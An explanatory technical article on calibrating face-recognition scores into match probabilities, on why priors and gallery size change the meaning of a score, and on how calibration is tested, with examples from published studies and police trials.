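| Known answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pooling | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The impostor pair in fifth place scored higher than two genuine pairs. Pooling gives all three pairs a probability of 0.67, the fraction of them that are genuine. The result is a step function, and a new pair gets the probability of the step its score falls on.

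In the seven-pair example, the two highest-scoring pairs get a probability of 1, although two pairs are too few to show that an impostor can never score that high. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, so no later evidence could lower it. Larger calibration sets make the steps finer but leave the same problem at both ends of the score range. Morrison also warns that the likelihood ratio can jump at some scores and stay flat over a wide range of others, and that the staircase may fit its training data too closely to work well on new pairs.

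### Density estimates

A third approach estimates the two humps and divides one by the other. Kernel density estimation puts a small bell curve on top of every calibration score and adds them up. For n genuine scores s₁ to sₙ,

g(s) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ) / h)

where K is the standard normal curve and h, the bandwidth, sets how wide each small curve is. The developer does the same with the impostor scores to obtain f, and Bayes' rule does the rest. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the humps, but the bandwidth matters a great deal. In Morrison's tests, a very small bandwidth made the likelihood ratio jump about as the score changed, and a very large one flattened it to nearly 1 over a broad range of scores.

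Neto and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, which they write as h = N^(−1/5) for N scores. Software usually multiplies this by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes a large difference on a cosine scale. With 10,000 scores, N^(−1/5) is 0.158, which is wider than the humps in the worked example, whose standard deviation is 0.10. Multiplying by that standard deviation reduces the bandwidth to 0.016.

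Density estimates are least reliable where scores are rare. Morrison's estimated likelihood ratio rose with the score, as it should, but dropped sharply just below the highest genuine score in the training data. A face-recognition system with that fault would report lower confidence for two almost identical images than for a slightly less similar pair. The drop occurs because there are so few examples in that range that both density estimates are close to zero, and their ratio depends on a handful of calibration pairs.

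Fitting a normal curve to each hump, each with its own width, doesn't solve this, because the wider curve is higher at both extremes. If genuine scores vary more than impostor scores, for example, an extremely low score will be rated a probable match. Morrison saw a related reversal at the upper end, where impostor scores were more spread out.

### How the methods compare

Researchers can rarely check a likelihood ratio directly, because they don't know the true one. Morrison therefore simulated a population of 1,000 sources, each with a known distribution of measurements, so that he could calculate the correct ratio for every comparison. He then trained each method on 3,000 same-source and 148,500 different-source scores, and repeated this with 100 random samples. The errors below are for scores that account for how unusual a measurement is as well as how similar the two measurements are.

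| Method | Median error (log₁₀ of the likelihood ratio) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.072 | 1.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.088 | 1.2 |
| Logistic scaling | 0.124 | 1.3 |
| Two normal curves, equal widths | 0.281 | 1.9 |
| Two normal curves, separate widths | 0.552 | 3.6 |

A factor of 1.3 means that a typical ratio of 19 might come out as 25 or 15. Logistic scaling did far better than fitting normal curves of equal width, even though the two methods give the same results when the score distributions really are normal. The impostor scores in the simulation were heavily skewed, and their long tail inflated the estimated width of both normal curves. Logistic scaling doesn't estimate the distributions, so the tail distorted its results less.

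Morrison's test used a large set of simulated measurements rather than face data. Although isotonic regression had lower error in that test, he prefers smoother methods for casework. He cites simulations by Ali in which logistic scaling was the most accurate method with only 20 same-source and 1,000 different-source scores. It seems reasonable to start with logistic scaling when genuine pairs are scarce, and to use a more flexible method only if there are enough pairs to show that the S-shaped logistic curve is wrong.

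### Angular Scaling Calibration

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, take a different starting point. They calculate confidence in the system's decision, so a high value can mean "certainly the same person" or "certainly different people". Like the "intuitive confidence" described by Huber and colleagues, their measure is based on the distance between the score and the threshold. For a cosine score s and a threshold τ,

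d = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s ≥ τ

d = (τ − s) / (1 + τ) if s < τ

confidence = ½ + ½d

A pair exactly at the threshold gets a confidence of 50 percent, and a pair with a cosine of 1 or −1 gets 100. Without further adjustment, these confidences are much too low for ordinary pairs. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.35, an average genuine pair scores 0.65 and gets 73 percent, when the correct figure is almost 100. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.50, the same pair's confidence drops to 65 percent.

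Angular Scaling Calibration (ASC) is their correction. It converts the cosine back into an angle, stretches and shifts the angle, and takes the cosine again:

s′ = cos(w · arccos(s) + b)

It changes the threshold in the same way and then recalculates the confidence from the new score and threshold. Stretching the score itself wouldn't work, because the threshold and the ends of the scale would stretch too, and the confidence would stay the same.

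To learn w and b, Xu and colleagues assign each calibration pair a target of 1 if it is genuine and −1 if it is an impostor pair, then minimise the average squared difference between s′ and the target. This method can produce a probability. If a share P of the pairs at some score are genuine, the squared error is smallest when s′ equals the average target, which is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. When the adjusted threshold is 0, the confidence of a match is ½ + ½s′, which equals P. In their tests on deciding whether two people in a set of family photographs were related, the adjusted thresholds were close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.08.

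An operator may have reasons to set a much stricter threshold, but the formula still gives 50 percent to a pair at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.427 in the worked example, a pair at the threshold would get 50 percent even though its chance of being genuine is 99 percent.

The stretching also has a limit, because Xu and colleagues' proof that ASC never changes a match decision requires every adjusted angle to stay between 0 and 180 degrees. Nearly all scores in the worked example lie between −0.25 and 0.95, which correspond to angles of 104 and 18 degrees. Keeping those angles within bounds limits w to about 2.1. With an original threshold of 0.35, a pair that scores 0.427 then gets a confidence of 57 percent instead of 99. A larger w would bring the confidence closer to 99 percent, but it would push many angles past the limits, where the cosine changes direction and higher scores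 get lower confidence. Cutting the angles off at 0 and 180 degrees would prevent that, but many different scores would then get the same confidence.

Xu and colleagues report that ASC greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. On LFW, a set of news photographs, the ECE of their largest network fell from 28.48 percent to 0.78 percent. Before ASC, the network's average confidence was 71 percent, although 99.55 percent of its decisions were correct. ASC raised the average confidence to 98.8 percent. On IJB-C, a harder set of images and video taken in uncontrolled conditions, the ECE of the corresponding network fell from 29.64 percent to 0.47 percent.

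Most of that improvement comes from correcting the distance measure that Xu and colleagues introduced themselves. Comparing ASC with other calibration methods is more informative, and those differences are small. Across eight combinations of network and settings on LFW and IJB-C, ASC had the lowest error in five and isotonic regression in the other three. For the largest network on LFW, isotonic regression had an error of 0.16 percent, compared with 0.78 percent for ASC.

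The IJB-C figures also make every method look better than it is, because the test has 15.6 million impostor pairs and fewer than 20,000 genuine ones. A program that called every pair different would be right 99.88 percent of the time, and could get a very low calibration error by stating 99.88 percent confidence each time. Xu and colleagues left out Platt scaling because, they said, it doesn't apply directly to face verification. But Salvador and colleagues list it among the standard methods for converting a face-matching score, and Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, fit it to cosine scores as the first stage of one of their own methods. So the published results don't establish whether ASC improves on Platt scaling, the simplest alternative.

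### What stays the same after conversion

Any conversion that always rises with the score keeps the pairs in the same order, as squaring the outputs of system A does. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.399 on the score accepts the same pairs as a threshold of 95 percent on the probability. Logistic scaling keeps the order whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two pairs, and a density estimate keeps the order only where g(s) / f(s) keeps rising.

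This makes the conversion safe to add to an existing product but limits what it can do, because two pairs with the same score always get the same probability, whatever else distinguishes them. In Morrison's simulation, the median error with density estimates was 0.204 when scores measured similarity alone, compared with 0.088 when they also reflected how unusual the measurements were. Unusualness matters because a close resemblance between two very ordinary faces is weaker evidence than the same resemblance between two unusual ones. Cosine similarity compares only the two embeddings, so Morrison's objection to scores based on similarity alone seems to apply to it, although a face network may learn something during training about which features are common.

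Brown and Russell point out that, for faces, the same cosine score can correspond to different match probabilities in different regions of the embedding space. Images of people who were scarce in the training data tend to fall in regions where the network has had less training. On RFW, a test set of 24,000 pairs in four ethnic groups, a single conversion from score to probability overestimated the match probability for Asian pairs and underestimated it for Caucasian pairs. Salvador and colleagues found a similar pattern in false matches. When a single threshold let through 5 percent of all impostor pairs, Black people were 15 times as likely as white people to be falsely matched, and calibrating the cosine scores didn't reduce the bias.

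Their alternative, FairCal, sorts embeddings into clusters and learns a separate conversion for each, without using ethnicity labels. It reduced the factor of 15 to 1.2. Brown and Russell add the midpoint between the two embeddings to the calibration formula, so the conversion can vary smoothly across the embedding space. Both methods can change the order of pairs, so they can improve or worsen match decisions. One of Brown and Russell's versions, a small neural network with 527,361 parameters, was trained on part of LFW's 6,000 pairs. At a threshold that accepted one impostor pair in 1,000, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 62.9 percent to 44.7 percent with this network and rose to 69.8 percent with their simpler linear version.

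### Whose probability is it?

A conversion learned from a calibration set reflects the pairs in that set, including the proportion that are genuine, which is the easiest part to correct. Morrison had 49.5 different-source scores for every same-source score, so a curve fitted to the raw counts would have included prior odds of 1 to 49.5. Subtracting the logarithm of those odds from the curve's log odds leaves the log likelihood ratio. Giving both groups equal total weight during fitting has the same effect. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), which uses logistic calibration to compare writing styles, makes equal priors a condition for reading the output as a log likelihood ratio. A user can then supply a prior that fits the case, which is essential when searching a large gallery.

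There is no similar correction for the kinds of people and images in the set, because they shape g and f. If a developer forms impostor pairs at random from a large collection, many will combine a man with a woman, or a teenager with a pensioner, and those pairs tend to score low. The resulting curve will give too high a match probability to two strangers of the same age and sex. Image quality has a similar effect. A curve learned from sharp portraits assigns 95 percent to a score of 0.399 even when one image is a dim camera frame, although the two humps for such frames may lie elsewhere. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method ignores image quality, and that two badly blurred faces could receive high confidence simply because their score is high.

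Calibration sometimes carries over to new images. When Xu and colleagues learned the scaling on IJB-C and applied it to LFW, the largest network's calibration error was 1.17 percent, slightly higher than the 0.78 percent it had when calibrated on LFW itself. But LFW consists mostly of frontal, well-lit faces, so this test went from harder images to easier ones. A company that calibrates on clear portraits and sells its software for street cameras goes from easier images to harder ones, which this test did not cover.

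## Why does the same score mean less in a search of many faces?

In the worked example, a match score of 0.427 has a likelihood ratio of 99. With a prior of one half, that gives a 99 percent chance that the two images show the same person. A prior of one half suits a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, but not a search. If a gallery holds 1,000 people and one of them is the person in the probe image, each entry starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 99 gives 99 to 999, or a probability of 9 percent.

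The drop happens because there are 999 impostor pairs for every genuine pair. A genuine pair is 99 times as likely as an impostor pair to score 0.427, so about 99 of every 1,098 comparisons with that score, or 9%, are genuine.

| Prior | Probability at a score of 0.427 | Score needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.427 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.503 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.542 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.657 |

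Genuine pairs in the example have an average score of 0.65. With a prior of one in a million, more than half of them would therefore score too low to reach 99 percent, even though the photographs are good.

### The best lookalike in a large gallery

Verification produces one score, but a search produces thousands or millions and shows the user only the highest. The software therefore selects the top candidate for its resemblance to the probe. If the right person isn't in the gallery, that candidate is the best lookalike, and a larger gallery has closer ones.

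The table below uses the impostor scores from the worked example, which have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The second column gives the median best impostor score, which half of all searches would exceed. The last column shows what a product would display if it converted that score with a prior of one half.

| People in gallery | Typical best impostor score | Displayed with a prior of one half |
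|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.296 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.370 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.431 | 99.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.533 | 99.998% |

A conversion that works well at a passport gate would therefore give a stranger 99.998 percent in a typical search of a million people that didn't include the right person. Real galleries contain twins and other relatives, so their top impostor scores may be even higher.

A candidate list of 20 different people includes at least 19 wrong ones, however good the software is. If the right person is in the gallery in only half of the searches, at most one listed face in 40 is correct on average. Calibrated probabilities for different people on one list can't add up to more than 100 percent, because at most one of them is the person in the probe. If a screen shows three people at 99, 97 and 95 percent, those percentages can't all be calibrated probabilities of being the right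 person.

### The chance of at least one false match

A threshold limits false matches, but its effect also depends on the size of the gallery. A single impostor stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N impostors stay below it is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

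P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the chance of a false match per search is 0.4 percent with 4,000 people in the gallery and 63 percent with a million. When this chance is small, it is close to N × FMR, where N is the number of people in the gallery, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the risk.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because every comparison in a search uses the same probe. A probe that resembles many gallery images can produce many false matches in one search. Suppose one probe in ten has an FMR of one in 100,000 and the other nine never match a stranger. The average FMR is still one in a million, and a search of a million people still produces one false match on average. But only about 10 percent of searches produce any, compared with 63 percent under the formula, and those that do typically produce about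 ten. The formula can instead underestimate the chance of a false match if the FMR comes from random pairs of people and the gallery consists mostly of people of the same age and sex as the person in the probe.

### Using every score in the search

A pairwise conversion ignores the other candidates' scores, which are also useful evidence. A score of 0.427 is more convincing if nobody else in the gallery has a similar score. In *Calibrated Confidence Scoring for Biometric Identification*, Gorodnichy and Hoshino of the Canada Border Services Agency use all the scores from a search to calculate a probability for each person in the gallery. They tested the idea on images of the iris, which some kiosks for registered travellers use instead of the face.

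Let pᵢ be the prior probability that the traveller is person i in the gallery, and let q be the probability that the traveller isn't enrolled at all. These add up to 1. If the traveller is person i, score i comes from the genuine distribution and all the others come from the impostor distribution. If the traveller isn't enrolled, every score comes from the impostor distribution. Applying Bayes' rule and cancelling the factors that these cases share leaves

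P(person i | all scores) = pᵢ LRᵢ / (p₁ LR₁ + … + p_N LR_N + q)

where LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio for person i's score. Gorodnichy and Hoshino's published formula is longer because it writes out the likelihood ratio for iris scores, but it is equivalent to this one.

Their small example has three enrolled people and six-bit iris codes. The traveller's code is identical to the first person's and differs from each of the others in three bits. Each bit differs half the time for an impostor and a third of the time for a genuine match, so an exact match has a likelihood ratio of 5.62 and three differences have a ratio of 0.70. If the traveller must be one of the three, with equal priors, the probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent. Their example leaves out the possibility that the traveller isn't enrolled, but the formula allows for it. With q at one half, the first person's probability drops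 to 56 percent and the other two drop to 7 percent each, leaving a 30 percent chance that the traveller is none of them.

In a large gallery, q can matter more than any other factor. For example, the top candidate in the earlier gallery of 1,000 faces might score 0.427, with a likelihood ratio of 99, while the likelihood ratios of the other 999 people add up to 2.

| Chance that the person is absent (q) | Probability that the top candidate is right |
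|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% |

If the person is certain to be in the gallery, the low scores of the other 999 candidates rule most of them out, and the top candidate gets a probability of 98 percent. If the chance that the person is absent, q, is 50 percent, the same scores give the top candidate only 9 percent. Gorodnichy and Hoshino recognise that q is usually unknown and suggest trying several values, so that the system reports a range. In their example, the range is 97.5 to 99.2 percent. In the table, varying q from 1 to 50 percent gives a range of 9 to 89 percent, which reflects the uncertainty but is hard to act on.

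### Is the result perfectly calibrated?

Gorodnichy and Hoshino call their scores "perfectly calibrated" whatever the gallery size or score distributions, but their proof requires the comparisons to be independent, the values of pᵢ and q to be correct, and both kinds of score to follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. They note that other distributions need a different formula. Face scores would need one because they are cosines rather than counts of differing bits.

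They tested the method on 595 iris images from a gallery of 100 people. Everyone was enrolled, so they set q to 0 and gave each person a prior of 1 percent. Each image produced 100 comparisons, and the table groups all 59,500 by the confidence the formula assigned.

| Stated confidence | Comparisons | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536 | 536 | 100% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
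| 0.5 to 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 328 | 9 | 2.7% |
| 0 to 0.01 | 2,725 | 15 | 0.55% |
| 0 | 55,832 | 16 | 0.03% |

The top row, which includes 90 percent of the searches, is excellent. In the second row, at least 90 percent of the comparisons should have been genuine, but only 55 percent were. Gorodnichy and Hoshino attribute the shortfall to small numbers and expect a test with 50,000 people would show good calibration. In a companion paper, *Score calibration for optimal biometric identification*, they say the 59 searches without a top confidence of 1 were too few for a statistically significant conclusion.

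The small sample is a poor explanation for the second row. If 22 independent searches each had at least a 90 percent chance of being right, the probability that 12 or fewer were right would be at most about 2 in 100,000.

The bottom row is also worse than it looks. They count it as confirmation because 0.03 percent is close to 0. But they rounded confidence to six decimal places, so a stated 0 means less than one in two million. Practically none of the 55,832 comparisons should have been genuine matches, but 16 were. So in 16 of the 595 searches, the method almost ruled out the right person. The test was also lenient, because they estimated the score distributions from the same images they used to check the result.

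A likely cause is that bad genuine scores were more common than the binomial curve predicts. When q is 0, the probabilities of the enrolled people must add up to 1, so if the right person scores badly, the formula shifts that person's probability to someone else. With a positive q, the system could instead assign some probability to the traveller not being enrolled, though that would also be wrong in this case.

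The method improved decisions, cutting the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) from 5.40 to 2.84 percent. This improvement is possible because the formula compares candidates within each search, so two people with the same score in different searches can get different probabilities. The iris results support using all the scores, but they don't show that the resulting probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

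### Wrong alerts in Western Australia

Live facial recognition runs a search for every face that passes a camera, and nearly all of those faces belong to people who aren't on the list. From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia tested such a system from marked vans. After three months they had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police gave the error rate as about 0.0009 percent, which is the eight errors divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.8 percent.

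The final figures, in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, show the same contrast.

| | After three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect, as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect, as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct, but they matter to different people. A passer-by has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of causing a wrong alert on each walk past the van, while an officer who has just received an alert faces about a 1 in 32 chance that it is wrong. The police published only the first rate, as a sign of high accuracy, though anyone can work out the second from their counts.

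Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, proposed a third denominator, the 122 people arrested. Its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, argued that the error rate will be known only when courts have heard their cases, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). If half were not convicted, he said, the rate would be 50 percent. But a court may acquit someone the camera identified correctly, so convictions are a poor measure of whether the software recognised the right face. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest.

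Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065 percent a false match rate, but that term means errors per comparison, and the figure is errors per search. Each search compares one face with everyone on the list. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the list at around 4,000 people, while AAP's *ai assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts it at 8,000. With 4,000 people, the trial made about 5.5 billion comparisons, so its nine errors give a false match rate of roughly one in 600 million. With 8,000, the rate would be half that, or roughly one in 1.2 billion.

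The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The trial produced 283 correct alerts, about one per 4,900 scans. If wanted people had been ten times rarer, the same software and threshold would have produced about 28 correct alerts and still about nine wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of the alerts would have been wrong. Crowds do differ in this way. The system produced one alert per 14,900 faces at the Perth Royal Show, compared with one per 4,200 elsewhere in the trial. If wrong alerts were as common per scan at the show as in the whole trial, one or two of its 15 alerts, around 10 percent, would have been wrong.

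The size of the watchlist also affects how many alerts are false. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 173 correct alerts and 2,297 incorrect ones, so 93 percent were wrong, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*. The force said its watchlist held half a million custody images. NEC, which built the system, had warned that large lists produce many false alerts, and it preferred lists in the tens of thousands or smaller. We can't tell from Cardiff how much list size contributed, because the force also blamed an old algorithm and poor images from other agencies. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives slightly different counts for the final, with 2,554 incorrect alerts out of 2,632, and reports that incorrect alerts had fallen to zero by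 2022.

Choosing who goes on the list can also help. From 383,356 scans, Essex Police got 61 alerts, one of which was wrong. Tony Porter of Corsight, which supplied the software, says in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* that using suspects from the area improves accuracy. He has an interest in the product, but his reasoning is sound. Local suspects are more likely to walk past the camera, so each person on the list has a higher prior probability of being the person scanned.

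### Who should supply the prior?

An organisation that keeps good records can estimate the prior for routine work. A border agency can count how often unenrolled travellers try its kiosks. A police force can count correct alerts per scan at each type of location, although this count leaves out wanted people the cameras missed. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists the watchlist size, threshold, alerts and faces seen for each deployment, which is most of the data needed for such an estimate.

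A score is harder to interpret in a search for an unknown suspect, because the prior depends on facts about the case that the software doesn't have. Suppose a man's face and a camera image score 0.500, with a likelihood ratio of 8,100. If other evidence had already put the odds that he is the man in the image at 1 to 10, the score raises them to 810 to 1, or 99.9 percent. If the only other information is that the culprit is one of about a million men in the region, and the software hasn't compared any of the others with the image, the probability is 0.8 percent.

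This is the main argument for following forensic voice examiners, who often report a likelihood ratio and leave the court to decide the prior, which is how likely the suspect was to be the right person before the comparison. A laboratory may not have seen the rest of the evidence and has no authority to judge it. If it reports a percentage that already includes a prior, the court can't see what somebody else assumed.

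People can also misread a likelihood ratio. An officer told that a score is "99 times more probable" if two photos show the same person could easily take this to mean a 99 percent chance that they do. One remedy is to print the probability of a correct match for several priors beside the ratio, such as 99 percent for a prior of one half, 50 percent for 1 in 100 and 9 percent for 1 in 1,000. The reader would still have to choose a prior, but could no longer overlook that choice.

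The prior must exclude the search result. An investigator who suspects a man because the software returned him and then treats the score as confirmation counts the same resemblance twice. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes removing the suggested name from the file and asking what reliable evidence would still connect that person to the offence. Similarly, a 2024 court settlement bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based on a facial-recognition lead and a lineup that followed from it, and requires detectives to document independent evidence.

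## How do you test whether 99 percent means 99 percent?

A tester collects pairs of face images that received a confidence of 99 percent, finds out which show the same person, and checks whether about 99 in every 100 do. Repeating this at other values shows whether the whole scale is calibrated. Choosing suitable pairs is harder than doing the arithmetic, and a face-recognition test contains much less evidence than its number of pairs suggests.

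### Choosing the pairs

The test pairs should come from the conditions in which people will use the system. For a camera above a shop door, each pair should contain a frame from that camera and the kind of photograph the shop keeps on file, and the frames should cover all the hours the shop is open. The testers must also establish whether each pair shows the same person without relying on the software, for example by asking volunteers to walk past the camera.

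Wrong labels distort the results most at the top of the scale. If testers label one in 100 genuine pairs as an impostor pair, a system that correctly gives all 100 a score of 100 percent will appear to be wrong 1 percent of the time. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) found the same image under two names in MS1MV3, a collection of photographs of 93,431 people. The two copies formed an "impostor" pair with a perfect score. After they merged such duplicates, their network missed 3.61 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in ten million, down from 72.11 percent.

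Nobody in the test set should appear in the calibration set, even in a different photograph. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, fit an S-shaped curve to the balance of genuine and impostor pairs in 400 narrow bands of distance, using the benchmark's own labels. They note that anyone using their confidence score in practice has to fit the curve on separate validation data.

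A test can also understate a network's errors if it includes people from the training data. Dai and colleagues took a network trained on WebFace42M, which covers about 2 million people, and tested it on MS1MV3. An automated comparison flagged 88.6 percent of the people in MS1MV3 as present in WebFace42M. At a false match rate of one in a million, the network missed 1.38 percent of genuine pairs in the full set, but 19.14 percent after the researchers removed the flagged people and the duplicates. Random subsets of the same size gave about the same result as the full set, so the smaller test size doesn't explain the increase.

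Much of the difference came from the highest impostor scores. One impostor pair in a million scored above 0.31 among people in the training data and above 0.53 among other people, although the two distributions were almost identical up to the 99.9th percentile. Dai and colleagues measured error rates rather than stated confidence, but the same problem would affect a conversion from score to probability. If developers fitted the conversion to people the network had trained on, a score of 0.45 would count as very strong evidence of a match, even though pairs of strangers outside the training data sometimes score that high.

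The proportion of genuine pairs in the test also has to match the prior used to compute the percentages. IJB-C, for example, has about 800 impostor pairs for every genuine pair, so if a system uses a prior of one half, testers should count each genuine pair 800 times.

### Comparing stated and observed shares

Few pairs receive exactly 99 percent, so testers sort the pairs into bands, such as 90 to 95 percent, and compare the average stated confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Calibrated bands lie on the diagonal, and over-confident bands below it. The diagram is easy to misread unless it also gives the number of pairs in each band.

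Two measures summarise the diagram in a single number. If band m has nₘ of the n pairs, an average stated confidence of cₘ and an observed share of oₘ, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE) are

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |oₘ − cₘ|

MCE = maxₘ |oₘ − cₘ|

The same system can have a different ECE depending on how its scores are divided into bands. System A from the first section gives 70 percent to every genuine pair and 60 percent to every impostor pair. If those scores fall in separate bands, the gaps are 30 and 60 points and the ECE is 45. If there are only two bands, above and below 50 percent, all 200 pairs fall into the upper one. Their average confidence is 65 percent and half are genuine, so the ECE drops to 15.

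Averaging over all pairs also hides errors in bands that contain few pairs. Because ECE measures error in percentage points, it treats a stated 99 percent that is really 98 the same as a stated 51 percent that is really 50, even though the first system makes twice as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies. MCE does expose a bad band, but it is very sensitive to chance. In a band of 25 pairs stated at 80 percent, even a perfectly calibrated system would typically be off by about 6 points.

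The Brier score and log loss do without bands. With pᵢ for the stated probability that pair i is genuine, and yᵢ equal to 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for an impostor pair,

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss is the average of the penalties used to fit logistic scaling. It differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. An impostor pair given a 99 percent probability of being a match adds 0.98 to the Brier total, and one given 99.9999 percent adds 1.00. The same pairs add 4.6 and 13.8 to the log loss total. The wider gap helps people who search large galleries, where the difference between those probabilities matters. But a single impostor pair given 100 percent makes the log loss infinite, even if the pair was mislabeled.

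Forensic scientists prefer a measure for likelihood ratios called Cllr, the cost of the log likelihood ratio. Zeinstra, Meuwly and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, give a formula equivalent to

Cllr = ½ [(1/n₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ)]

The first sum covers the n₁ genuine pairs and the second covers the n₀ impostor pairs. Each group has its own average, so the mix of genuine and impostor pairs doesn't affect Cllr. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1.

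The table shows all five measures for the three systems from the first section, using a prior of one half and a separate band for each distinct value.

| System | ECE | MCE | Brier score | Log loss | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% for genuine pairs, 60% for impostors) | 45 | 60 | 0.225 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| B (100% and 0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (50% for every pair) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 |

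ECE and MCE don't distinguish the perfect system B from the useless system C. The other three measures do, but they also give the badly calibrated A a slightly better score than C, because they reflect both calibration and how well a system separates genuine pairs from impostors.

Testers can use Cllr to separate calibration from discrimination. They apply isotonic regression to the test scores, which gives the best calibration possible without reordering the pairs, and calculate Cllr again. Zeinstra and colleagues call the result Cllr-min and the remainder, Cllr − Cllr-min, the calibration loss. For system A, Cllr-min is 0 and the calibration loss is 0.92, while for system C they are 1 and 0. In a small test, isotonic regression also fits chance patterns, which makes the calibration loss look too large. Cllr doesn't show which scores are wrong or in which direction, so testers still need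 a reliability diagram. *Score Calibration in Face Recognition* (2014) applied Cllr to faces, though ECE is now more common in face recognition. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* warns that studies are hard to compare because they use different datasets.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose testers check 300 independent pairs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or 4.9 percent. So testers need about 300 error-free pairs to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. In general, if n pairs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level is about 3/n.

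A test with no errors in 300 pairs would not show that 99 percent means 99 percent. A system calibrated at 99 percent makes about three errors in 300 pairs, so finding none suggests that the stated confidence is too low. Measuring the error rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Dai and colleagues cite two rules of thumb, one requiring at least 30 errors and the other, common in computer vision, accepting 10. With 10 errors, the estimated error rate is uncertain by about 62 percent either way, and with 30, by about 36 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, collecting 30 errors takes about 3,000 pairs and gives a range of roughly 98.6 to 99.4 percent for the share of correct results.

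All of those pairs must have received a confidence of about 99 percent. In the worked example with a mean impostor score of 0.05 and a mean genuine score of 0.65, only about one pair in 300 gets between 98.5 and 99.5 percent, so a balanced test would need more than 900,000 independent pairs to get 3,000 in that band. Testers can compute the scores first and label only the pairs in the band, as long as they choose pairs without knowing whether they match.

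### A thousand images of a hundred people

A small set of images can supply that many pairs, but the pairs are not independent. For example, 1,000 images give 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If the images show 100 people, ten images each, 4,500 pairs are genuine and 495,000 are impostor pairs. Each person appears in 9,900 impostor pairs, so one man with a very ordinary face could cause hundreds of false matches. A test on another 100 people might include no one like him and produce fewer false matches.

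Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out how much this matters. Suppose a test has the same number of images of each of G people. For every two people, the testers calculate the share of comparisons that falsely match. If V is the variance of that share, and C is the covariance between two such shares that have one person in common, the variance of the measured false match rate is

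[2V + 4(G − 2)C] / [G(G − 1)]

With 100 people, C counts 196 times as much as V, so even a 0.5 percent correlation between comparisons that share a person nearly doubles the variance.

Dai and colleagues turn the variance into an effective number of comparisons, which is how many independent ones would give an equally precise result:

N = p(1 − p) / variance

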